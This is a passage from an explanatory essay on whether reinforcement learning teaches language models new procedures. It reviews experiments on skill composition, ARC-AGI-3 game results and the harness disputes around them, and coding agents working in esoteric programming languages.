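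However, this result doesn't make reinforcement unnecessary. The best SFT data came almost entirely from a model that had already gone through RLVR, and the model fine-tuned on that data did about as well as the RLVR model. Under Byrnes's own rule, fine-tuning on such solutions counts as reinforcement, so RLVR would get the credit. The most successful demonstrations in Lin's experiments had a similar origin, and Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their usual teacher with DeepSeek-R1, another model trained with reinforcement.

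These experiments also don't show that solutions written by people would be enough. The survey by Yu and colleagues mentions a contrary finding by Chandra and colleagues (2025) that chains of thought paraphrased by a language model could work better than ones written by hand, even when the paraphrases contained errors. People may leave out steps that a model needs, as DeepSeek argued, or may write too differently from the model.

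Millidge claims that repeated SFT on a model's own successes does worse than RLVR, but Hou tested a different procedure, in which SFT models trained once on solutions from a finished RLVR run. Millidge's procedure has no already trained model to supply solutions, so the model improves only if each round of its own attempts produces better solutions than the last.

Hou's results narrow down the possible reasons for such a gap. SFT matched RLVR even though it imitated 98,000 wrong attempts, which GRPO would have made less probable. A model can therefore copy the outcome of reinforcement without training that discourages wrong attempts. Such training may still help a model find good solutions in the first place. In the parity task, however, keeping only the correct attempts would in theory be enough, although there the model already knew a method that always worked.

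A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same problems, with the same number of fresh attempts in every round. One copy would learn from its correct attempts by SFT and the other from all its attempts by GRPO. The SFT copy's training would also have to give more weight to problems of medium difficulty, as GRPO does. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether a gap between the copies came from the failed attempts or from the weighting of problems.

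## Whether models combine learned skills into new procedures

Hou's experiments suggest that imitation and reinforcement can leave a model with much the same methods. But an unfamiliar problem often requires combining several methods in a way that no training example showed. Experiments on composition, the joint use of two or more learned skills, test whether models can do this.

The clearest tests are experiments in which researchers decide what the model learns. They teach it skills A and B, withhold every problem that needs both from training, and then test it on those problems, so it can't succeed by recalling a training solution. If it fails, separate tests of A and B show whether it lacks one of the skills or only the ability to combine them.

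Suppose a model applies skill A correctly 90% of the time and skill B 80% of the time. If combining them adds no difficulty, it should solve about 72% of the problems that require both in sequence. A score far below 72% means that the model has trouble combining them. A score that rises only because A and B have become more reliable isn't evidence of a new procedure.

### From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))

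The best-known experiment of this kind is *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues (2025). Here, a skill is the ability to work out what a particular function does to a string of letters. Suppose f reverses a word and g doubles its last letter. Then f turns "lamp" into "pmal", and g turns it into "lampp", while g(f("lamp")) gives "pmall" and f(g("lamp")) gives "ppmal". A model that knows both functions must also apply them in the right order and pass the first result to the second function.

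The model first learned the individual functions, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for solving problems that combined two of them. It improved on pairs it hadn't practised and on chains of more than two functions, which the training didn't include. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these gains. The ability carried over to a different task without any practice on combinations in that task, provided the model already knew the individual skills it required.

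Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement can teach a model new skills built from old ones, which supports the view that it does more than improve skills the model already has. However, the notation f(g(x)) is common in mathematics and program code, so the pretraining data of any large language model includes nested functions. The idea of nesting was therefore probably familiar to the model, even though the particular pairs were new.

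### A model that never saw two parts together

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a less optimistic result in *Select and Improve*, using problems in arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Each problem renames the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols, which makes sums memorised in pretraining less useful. In an evaluation problem, the model starts from a given number and carries out a list of steps. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 10, then 9, then 3. In an inversion problem, the model is given the result and has to find the starting number.

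The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct two ways of solving such problems. Forward solutions take the steps in the given order, and backward solutions undo them from the end. Forward solutions suit evaluation and backward ones suit inversion. With the wrong method, the model has to build and solve an equation, which it finds much harder. After SFT on problems with 2 to 5 steps, the researchers applied GRPO either to more problems of that length or to problems with 6 to 9 steps. These are the percentages of problems with 6 to 9 steps that the models solved:

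| Solutions used in SFT | Type of problem | After SFT | After RLVR on 2–5 steps | After RLVR on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

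A model that had seen only one method never found the other. Its score on the unsuitable type of problem stayed near 9%, which is what guessing among eleven symbols would give. The model that had seen both methods initially chose between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, reinforcement taught it to use forward solutions for evaluation and backward ones for inversion, and longer problems then made each method more reliable. This is a clear example of learning when to use a known method, as Byrnes describes.

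The experiment on composition used problems with several parts, in which the answer to one part is used in the next. In a two-part example, the model first solves 5x = 5, which gives x = 1, and then solves y + x = 1, which gives y = 0. One model's SFT data included both ordinary and two-part problems, while another's included only ordinary ones. Both models were then trained with GRPO on problems with three to five parts.

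The first model improved substantially on the longer problems. The second didn't improve at all, although it had learned both evaluation and inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement extends composition to longer problems but doesn't teach it from scratch. They acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

### Why the two results may differ

The most important difference may be the length of the combinations each model practised first. Yuan's model practised on pairs and later coped with longer chains. Krishnamurthy's second model went straight from single problems to problems of three to five parts. It might have found the skill without a demonstration if it had practised two-part problems first. The researchers didn't test this, so their experiment shows that reinforcement failed when the jump in length was large, but not that it would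 fail with a smaller one.

Lucky guesses may also have made the reward unreliable. A model that picks one of eleven symbols at random is right 9% of the time, so 53% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. GRPO would then reward guesses that have nothing to do with composition, and over many problems these updates would mostly cancel out. With strings of letters, a guess is almost never right, so nearly every reward goes to an attempt that combined the functions correctly.

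The models may also have differed in what they had already seen. Yuan's problems use a notation that the model probably learned in pretraining. Krishnamurthy's problems use invented symbols and a fixed layout, and Krishnamurthy's model had just learned from SFT to write solutions for a single problem in that layout. That SFT may have made the model too rigid for reinforcement to help, as happened in Chu's street task, though Krishnamurthy's team chose the best SFT checkpoint rather than the last.

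On this reading, the two results are compatible because reinforcement teaches a model to combine skills only at what Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the edge of competence, where some attempts already succeed. Demonstrations, short combinations and familiar notation can each bring a model to that point.

### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied questions that depend partly on facts in the prompt and partly on facts the model learned in training, a combination that matters for systems that look up documents. For example, the prompt states that Amina Khan is the chief editor of a magazine, and the model has to name the occupation of the editor's business partner. It must read Khan's name in the prompt and recall the rest from memory.

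The researchers invented people and wrote biographies for them, using 39 relations such as "spouse" and "business partner", so that the answers couldn't come from pretraining. They taught the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B some of these facts and put others only in prompts. Every question required following a path of two to five relations. Memory questions used only learned facts, context questions used only facts from the prompt, and combined questions used both.

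The combined questions had three degrees of novelty. Some followed a path of relations used in training but were about different people. Others joined relations from training into a new path. The hardest included at least one relation that was in no training question, although the model had learned the word for it in pretraining. The table gives the percentages of combined questions answered correctly.

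| Training | Familiar paths | New paths | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on memory and context questions | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| The same kinds of question, first SFT, then RLVR | 28.4 | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| SFT on memory and context questions, then RLVR on combined ones | 73.1 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
| SFT on combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |
| SFT on all three kinds | 80.1 | 62.9 | 43.3 |

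Learning the two skills separately was not enough for a model to combine them reliably. On familiar paths, models trained only on memory questions or only on context questions answered 94% and 99% of the corresponding questions. The model trained on both kinds answered 35% of the combined questions, compared with the roughly 93% that those two rates would suggest. Reinforcement on the separate skills did not improve its scores, but reinforcement on 12,800 combined questions, fewer than a tenth of those available, doubled them. The model needed both skills first, as the same reinforcement generalised poorly when SFT had included only memory or only context questions.

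Cheng and colleagues recommend teaching single skills by SFT, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model to combine them. The advantage over using SFT on combined questions before reinforcement learning is smaller than this table suggests. When both recipes used the same pool of combined questions, with three runs of each, the recommended recipe scored 48.8% on unseen relations and the alternative 31.5%. Their results were nearly the same on familiar paths (83.1% and 80.3%) and new paths (66.3% and 67.5%). With a small Llama model, starting with single skills was 20 points better on unseen relations but 9 to 13 points worse on familiar and new paths. Joining known relations in a new order therefore didn't depend on the recommended recipe.

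SFT also did better than the paper's argument implies. SFT on all three kinds of question reached 43.3% on unseen relations, not far below the 50.9% with reinforcement. SFT on combined questions alone failed. The researchers object that the mixture is less realistic because combined examples are hard to collect, but the result shows that imitation can teach this combination.

The effect of reinforcement is clearest in the model's errors. For questions the model got wrong both before and after RLVR, the researchers located the first wrong step. Before RLVR, it came on average 18.5% of the way along the path, and 86% of these errors concerned facts in the prompt. Afterwards, it came 71.8% of the way along, and 70% of the errors concerned facts from memory. The model had largely learned to switch between the prompt and its memory, and now failed mostly because it couldn't recall a fact.

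They also compared pass@k with up to 512 attempts. After SFT on single skills, the model trained with RLVR stayed ahead throughout, which they take as proof that reinforcement created something new. After SFT on combined questions, the lead disappeared by 32 attempts. The first result is suggestive, but by the end of SFT the model gave very high probability to one next word at each step, so its 512 attempts may have differed too little to show everything it could do.

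Although the paper calls memory and context questions atomic, they already required chains of two to five facts. SFT had therefore shown how to chain facts, and the model only had to learn to switch between memory and context. Before reinforcement began, it also answered about a quarter of the hardest combined questions correctly. Its success is consistent with the failure in Krishnamurthy's study, because this model had already seen a form of composition and had correct answers for reinforcement to build on.

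### New shapes of expression in Countdown

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) criticise Yuan's experiment for treating composition only as applying one skill after another, which is the simplest kind. Solving a longer chain may only require repeating the same kind of step more times, and they call success on such problems length generalisation. They use the term compositional generalisation only for success on problems of the same length whose solution has a new structure.

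The difference is easy to see in Countdown, the number puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues used. Replacing the numbers in a solution with letters gives its shape, so 8/2 + 5 = 9 has the shape A/B + C. The usual way of generating puzzles, random construction, strongly favours simple shapes because it can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one. Park and colleagues therefore chose the shape first and then looked for suitable numbers, so that all shapes were about equally common.

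Qwen2.5 models trained on puzzles with three and four numbers, using GRPO without any SFT beforehand, showed length generalisation by solving some puzzles with five and six numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 68% of the five-number puzzles and 41% of the six-number puzzles at least once. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 75% and 45%, respectively.

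For the other kind, they removed all puzzles built on A/B + C and its four-number extensions, such as A/B + C + D and A/(B + C) + D. The smallest model still learned to solve puzzles with these shapes, first with three numbers and then with four. It must have drawn on what it had learned from other shapes, since nobody had demonstrated these shapes or built practice puzzles around them.

Two things weaken this result as evidence of a new procedure. The base model could already write the withheld shapes but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, so reinforcement again seems to have taught the model when to use the shapes. Withholding a solution is also hard in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own solutions. If a practice puzzle has a second solution with a withheld shape, the model can be rewarded for finding it.

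The experiment also shows that expressions ending in a complicated part were the least reliable. For example, the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6 can reach the target 24 as 6/(1 − 3/4), where the bracket equals a quarter. A model writes from left to right, so it has to start dividing 6 before it has written the bracket that makes the division useful. Among expressions whose last operation is division, the smallest model's attempts reached the target 88% of the time when both sides were equally complex, 77% when the left side was more complex and 61% when the right side was.

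Park and colleagues call this need to look ahead a fundamental barrier. That seems too strong, because the gap shrinks in larger models. With 7 billion parameters, the last two figures were 83% and 80%, and for subtraction the second was slightly higher than the first (84% and 86%). They also found that proofs with a complicated second half made up 29% of a theorem-proving model's output after reinforcement, compared with 35% of its SFT data, but they had no copy of the model from before reinforcement to compare it with.

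### Practising the parts or practising the whole

Developers would like to train on single skills, because short tasks are easier to write and check. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested whether this is enough. Their tasks involve data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. In a single-skill task, the model performs one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed task, it performs several operations in sequence, such as making that same insertion, then deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

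Starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, they trained one copy with GRPO on single operations and another on sequences of operations, then tested both on larger problems. They used three kinds of composition:

- the same operation repeated
- a mixture of insertions and deletions
- a task whose branches the model has to compute separately and then merge

In all three kinds of task, practice on sequences improved performance on the composed tasks and maintained or improved it on single operations. Practice on single operations gave only a small gain on repeated operations, little or none when insertions alternated with deletions, and almost none on tasks with branches. The researchers found the same pattern for mixed operations with an Olmo and a Llama model.

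They explain this with an upper bound on how often a model fails at a composed task:

chance of failure ≤ C × error rate on single operations

To find C, one divides the expected number of times each situation occurs in a correct solution by that situation's share of the single-skill practice, and takes the largest ratio. C is at least the number of steps, and much larger if sequences often lead to situations that are rare in the single-skill practice. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and half of them require an awkward kind of deletion that makes up only 1% of that practice. Then C is 10/0.01, or 1,000. A model that gets this deletion wrong 10% of the time and everything else right has an error rate of 0.1% on single-skill practice, but it fails 65% of the 20-step tasks.

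Errors don't accumulate in the other direction, from sequences to single operations. If a wrong first step always ruins the result, a model can't get the first step wrong more often than it fails at the whole task. A model that does well on sequences must therefore also do well on the operations that start them.

The comparison favours sequences in two ways, though. Both copies had the same number of training steps, but each sequence contained several operations, so the second copy practised far more of them. In the tasks with branches, even the untrained model got nearly all single operations right, so GRPO could teach the first copy hardly anything there. The first copy's failure still suggests that training a model on parts it has already mastered may not teach it to combine them.

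The researchers gave the models no worked sequences before reinforcement, yet the models learned to handle sequences better. This suggests that developers don't always need to add demonstrations of the particular combination of skills. However, the models started from instruction-tuned versions that could already solve some of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show composition arising from nothing.

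Some tests required a skill that the training hadn't covered. In one, the model had to organise points with several coordinates after practising with single numbers. In others, it had to recognise a data-structure problem in a story about clinic appointments or travel between galaxies. Practice on sequences brought only modest gains on these tests. He et al. conclude that experience in combining skills isn't enough when the model lacks a skill that the task requires.

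### OMEGA and three kinds of generalisation

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this question in competition mathematics. They wrote 40 problem-generating programs, each designed around one method, and used them to test three kinds of generalisation adapted from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity.

Exploratory generalisation means applying a known method to a harder case. For example, a model trained to count rectangles in an octagon has to count them in a twelve-sided figure. Compositional generalisation means combining two methods the model learned separately. Transformative generalisation means using a different method because the familiar one no longer works.

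A counting problem illustrates the third kind. In training, the model has to count the different five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's. It can go through the cases by the number of c's. In the test, it has to count the words of length n that can be formed from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases becomes unmanageable, but the model can instead subtract the excluded words from the total. Without any limit on copies there would be 3ⁿ words, and the limit rules out only the three that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

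The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time. The model improved on harder problems of the same kind (exploratory generalisation), but unevenly. On a family of logic puzzles, the base model solved about 30%, and reinforcement learning added 61 percentage points on puzzles of the difficulty used in training and 53 on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points respectively.

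Reinforcement also taught separate skills well, with accuracy often above 69%. Accuracy on problems about rotated polygons, for example, rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. If a model has two skills at 69% and combining them adds no difficulty, it should solve about 48% of problems that need both. But accuracy on the combined problems mostly rose by a few points or not at all. It rose more for two pairs of skills, by 7.5 and 15 points. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced one skill in the pair with a related one and often vanished when they replaced both, which suggests that the skills in a pair have to fit together closely.

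Some of these combinations may require more than the two skills being combined. In one, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, the real roots of polynomials, and then has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that found all the real roots of both polynomials would find none in common and miss it. The model has to factorise the polynomials fully or adapt the whole-number method to them, and neither kind of practice problem teaches that. Sun and colleagues deliberately avoided problems that a model could solve by applying the skills in turn, which makes their test stricter than Yuan's chains but also makes a failure harder to interpret.

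Differences in training may also explain much of the contrast between *OMEGA* and Yuan's results. In *OMEGA*, the model practises only separate skills and is never rewarded for combining them. In experiments by He and those on invented biographies, this kind of practice rarely transferred to combinations. Yuan rewarded the model for some combinations and tested it on others. Together, these studies suggest that models seldom start combining skills merely because they have mastered each one, but that practising some combinations can help with others.

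On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. The one clear gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. On matrix rank problems that called for a different approach, the base model solved about 70%, and reinforcement training on the familiar method lowered this by 30 points. The familiar method had become so dominant that the model lost some of its flexibility.

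These results come from short training runs on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what the largest systems can do now. They are better evidence of how a small amount of practice on one method affects a model's use of other methods.

### Linking ordinary mathematics problems

If practice on combinations helps, developers need many combined problems. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) generates them automatically from existing problems. It names the numerical answer to one problem X, replaces a number in a second problem with Y, and adds a sentence relating X to Y. In the paper's example, X is the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, which is 5 + 2 = 7. Y is 6 less than X, so it is 1. The second problem asks the model to simplify an expression containing Y. The result is 16p + 2Y − 33, which equals 16p − 31. The program checks only this final answer,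 but the model can hardly get it right without solving the first problem.

The method addresses a shortage of problems hard enough to train on. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems, it soon solved about 75% of them on every attempt, and problems the model always solves give GRPO no training signal. Linking two easy problems makes a harder one, which the model sometimes fails. The researchers generated about 199,000 linked pairs and compared training on these with training on the original problems for the same number of updates. The test used chains of three problems, longer than any in training.

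| Model | RLVR on single problems | RLVR on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.27% | 69.39% |
| 8 billion | 46.42% | 73.73% |
| 14 billion | 70.09% | 80.35% |
| 30 billion | 58.49% | 78.38% |

The models in the first column had also been through reinforcement learning, so the difference reflects what they practised. The effect is large, but the models may not have acquired a new procedure. If the three parts were independent, the smallest model would need to solve each part 74% of the time to reach 40% overall, and 89% of the time to reach 69%, so greater reliability on each part could account for the gain. In Park's terms, this is length generalisation, because the model had practised passing one answer to the next part and now had to do it twice.

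Other comparisons show that the link between the problems matters. With 12,000 training problems in each case, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% over six ordinary tests after training on linked pairs and 28.1% after training on single problems. The average fell to 24.8% when the two problems in a prompt weren't connected. It was 28.0% when they were linked but the model was given the first answer, so the benefit depended on having to work that answer out. Only 0.43% of the attempts examined reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate one. Rewarding the final answer therefore also checks an intermediate step, which it doesn't do on ordinary problems.

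Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to such checks and partly to compositional generalisation, but the extra difficulty may also have contributed. They linked 7,200 problems that a partly trained model always solved, and training on the linked problems raised its average from 22.2% to 24.9%. Training on the unlinked problems, with up to 32 attempts at each to find an occasional failure to learn from, raised it only to 22.6%. Linking helped here because it turned problems that had become too easy into ones of suitable difficulty, which would be useful even if the model learned nothing about composition.

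### The experiments compared

| Study | Skills taught | Combination withheld | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Individual string functions | Unpractised pairs and longer chains | RLVR on other pairs | Improved on both; next-token training on the same data did not |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Evaluation and inversion modulo 11 | Problems of 3–5 parts, absent from SFT | SFT with or without 2-part examples, then RLVR on 3–5 parts | Improved only with 2-part examples in SFT |
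| Cheng and colleagues | Chains of facts from memory or from the prompt | Combined questions with unseen relations | SFT on each skill, then RLVR on other combined questions | 24.1% rose to 50.9% |
| Park and colleagues | Other expression shapes in Countdown | A/B + C and its four-number extensions | RLVR without SFT | Model learned to use the withheld shapes |
| He and colleagues | Single operations on data structures | Sequences of operations | RLVR on single operations | Little or no transfer; RLVR on sequences improved both |
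| Sun and colleagues | Pairs of mathematical methods, taught separately | Problems that integrate both | RLVR on the separate methods | Little or no gain for most pairs; 7.5 and 15 points for two |
| Sun and colleagues | A familiar method | Problems that need a different one | RLVR on the familiar method | Near zero in most cases |
| Xu and colleagues | Linked pairs of mathematics problems | Chains of three | RLVR on pairs, compared with RLVR on single problems | 69.39% against 40.27% with 4 billion parameters |

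## How far current models get on unfamiliar tasks

In the experiments on composition, researchers chose the training data, so they knew which combinations were new. Outsiders don't know this about the strongest models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but describes the training only in general terms.

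This secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude from a good result. Without the training text, they can't check whether it contained a test problem or a similar one. Without the base model, they can't repeat the pass@k comparisons that Yue and colleagues made. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also keep their models' raw chains of thought private, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. A high score therefore shows what a finished system can do, but not whether it learned its method through imitation or reinforcement. Outsiders can still choose tasks the training data are unlikely to cover, such as newly designed games, programs in obscure languages and unsolved mathematical problems.

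### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designs tests that people can pass without special training but AI systems can't. Its latest, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to rely on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced, so the games test composition with rules the player has only just discovered.

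In the game ka59, for example, the grid shows two characters and two target outlines. The player has to work out that it can switch between the characters and that winning depends on matching shapes and pushing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 played it. The model finished the first level in 37 actions, although it wrongly reasoned that clicking teleported the character. This mistake did no harm until the second level, which required the real rule. There the model tried to fill each target by clicking on it, and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game.

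ARC Prize studied 160 runs in which Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 played unfamiliar games. Most often, the models noticed what an action did to one object but didn't work out how that could help them win. They also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Sokoban and Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. Sun and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where practising one method made a model worse at problems that needed another.

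The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on whether it wins:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the number a typical successful human tester needed. A model that takes twice as many actions as the tester gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, finishing only the first one at human speed earns 1/15 of the points, or 6.7%.

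A score of 100% requires finishing every level and roughly matching the human baseline in each game overall, since faster levels can make up for slower ones. When ARC Prize states that humans can solve all the games, it means only that at least two of ten testers finished each game the first time they saw it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

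### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, which the April revision of the paper gives as 0.50%. A model could reach that score by finishing only the first of five levels in every game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as the human baseline. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of 55 games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

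Astra scored 62.7% with what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness. A harness is the program that shows the model each frame of the game, carries out the model's moves and controls how much of the earlier play remains available to it. With another harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9% on the same games.

The second harness grew out of a complaint by OpenAI. In July, the company's researchers looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and found two problems with its memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material, a feature called compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output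 tokens. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses standard settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. It has since decided to report both kinds of score.

Astra's results on the private games show how much memory matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
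| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Oddly, on the Standard harness it scored twice as high with no effort as with low effort. This may be because a model that doesn't reason in private puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, the Standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself.

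Some critics think the 99.9% is inflated, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. But ARC Prize describes the adapter as preserving the model's reasoning and compacting long conversations, and neither feature contains advice about the games. A harness that does contain such advice can greatly raise a model's score on one game without helping it on others. In early tests, one handcrafted harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

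The adapter's score is therefore reasonable evidence of what Astra can work out when it remembers its own reasoning, but it's a poor basis for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The settings can't explain the whole improvement, though, because Sol had the same two features when it scored 38.3% on easier games.

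Developers have reported near-perfect results for other systems. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, the software project Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores, lists a system called Tycho at 100% on the public games. Scores on the public games are weak evidence of ability on unfamiliar tasks, since ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves.

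### What Astra did in the games

Astra's notes suggest that it succeeded by translating each game into a compact code of its own, in which a planned sequence of moves might read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, contrary to ARC Prize's expectation that models would need much more exploration than people even after they learned to win. However, this measure counts only moves in the game, not the computing between them. The run with the adapter cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

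In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program that found routes. It then added the rules of combat, modelled the guards' patrols and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Route-finding and simulation are standard programming techniques that Astra could have learned from text, but it hadn't been told the rules of this game and combined the techniques to fit them. The small models had trouble with a similar task in the controlled experiments, but in those experiments the researchers knew that the combination was new.

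### Whether developers trained on similar games

Keeping the games private stops a developer from training on them, but not from training on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize believes developers did this with its two earlier tests, in which the player infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A developer can ask a model to invent more such puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the cycle. This combines imitation and reinforcement, and after enough rounds little in the private puzzles is new to the model.

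A prompt gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzle grids as numbers, without naming the test or mentioning any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code ARC Prize uses. This shows that the model was familiar with the test's format, but not how much it had trained on such puzzles or how much its score depended on this.

ARC Prize tried to make this kind of preparation less useful for the new games by giving the private games rules that mostly don't appear in the public ones. It also treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. But every game ends with a win that a program can detect, so a developer could still generate many other games with hidden rules and use them for RLVR. A model trained this way would have learned how to explore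 small games, which is a real skill but narrower than the ability to handle novelty in general.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models succeed where their base model has enough knowledge of a field and a program can check the results exactly. Astra's score would be strong evidence against this limit if Astra had never trained on games like those in the test, but would be consistent with the limit if it had. The available description of Astra's training leaves both possibilities open. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

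### Programs in rare languages

Changing the form of the answer to an easy problem can also make memory less useful. The programming language Brainfuck has only eight commands. A Brainfuck program that prints "hi" can consist of 104 plus signs, a full stop, one more plus sign and another full stop, because computers store the two letters as 104 and 105. The same task is trivial in Python, and models have seen far more Python than Brainfuck.

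Han and colleagues gave six models the full rules of two programming languages, Brainfuck and Befunge, the second of which runs programs in different directions across a grid. With ten worked examples, GPT-4o printed two-letter words correctly in Brainfuck 13% of the time, compared with 65% for o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o never succeeded at copying five characters, while o1 succeeded 95% of the time. Han and colleagues think reinforcement learning probably contributed to o1's lead. The Befunge results don't support that explanation, because o1 printed 93% of the words correctly and GPT-4o printed all of them. Neither model wrote a correct Befunge program for factorials or Fibonacci numbers. These models date from 2024, so their scores are mainly useful as a baseline.

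At first, newer models seemed to do little better. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five of them in March on 80 short problems in five rare programming languages. GPT-5.4 got the best result, 11.2% in Befunge, although models solved all 80 problems in Python. Adding worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference. *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that such examples mostly activate what a model learned in training and don't teach it anything new.

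By June, the picture had changed completely. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reused the problems in four of the five languages, but tested coding agents, which are models with tools for writing and running programs. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives these solve rates:

| Agent | Problems solved |
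|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, very high effort | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% |

The same model, GPT-5.4, went from solving about a tenth of the problems to nearly all of them in three months. As the title of the June paper indicates, the agents relied on metaprogramming, or writing a program that writes another program. A model that has to produce 104 plus signs one token at a time can easily lose count, but one line of Python produces the right number. Feedback from running the code was probably not the main reason for the improvement, since the March study had also tried that.

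The best agents didn't need to become fluent in Brainfuck, because they could work out a solution in Python and translate the result. This is composition in the sense of the controlled experiments, since it combines knowledge of Brainfuck's rules with skill in Python. But the combination may not be new, because Brainfuck and Befunge both date from 1993 and programmers have long written tools that generate Brainfuck code. A language invented after a model's training would be a stricter test. The gap between the strongest and weakest agents shows that having tools isn't enough.

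### Longer and altered puzzles

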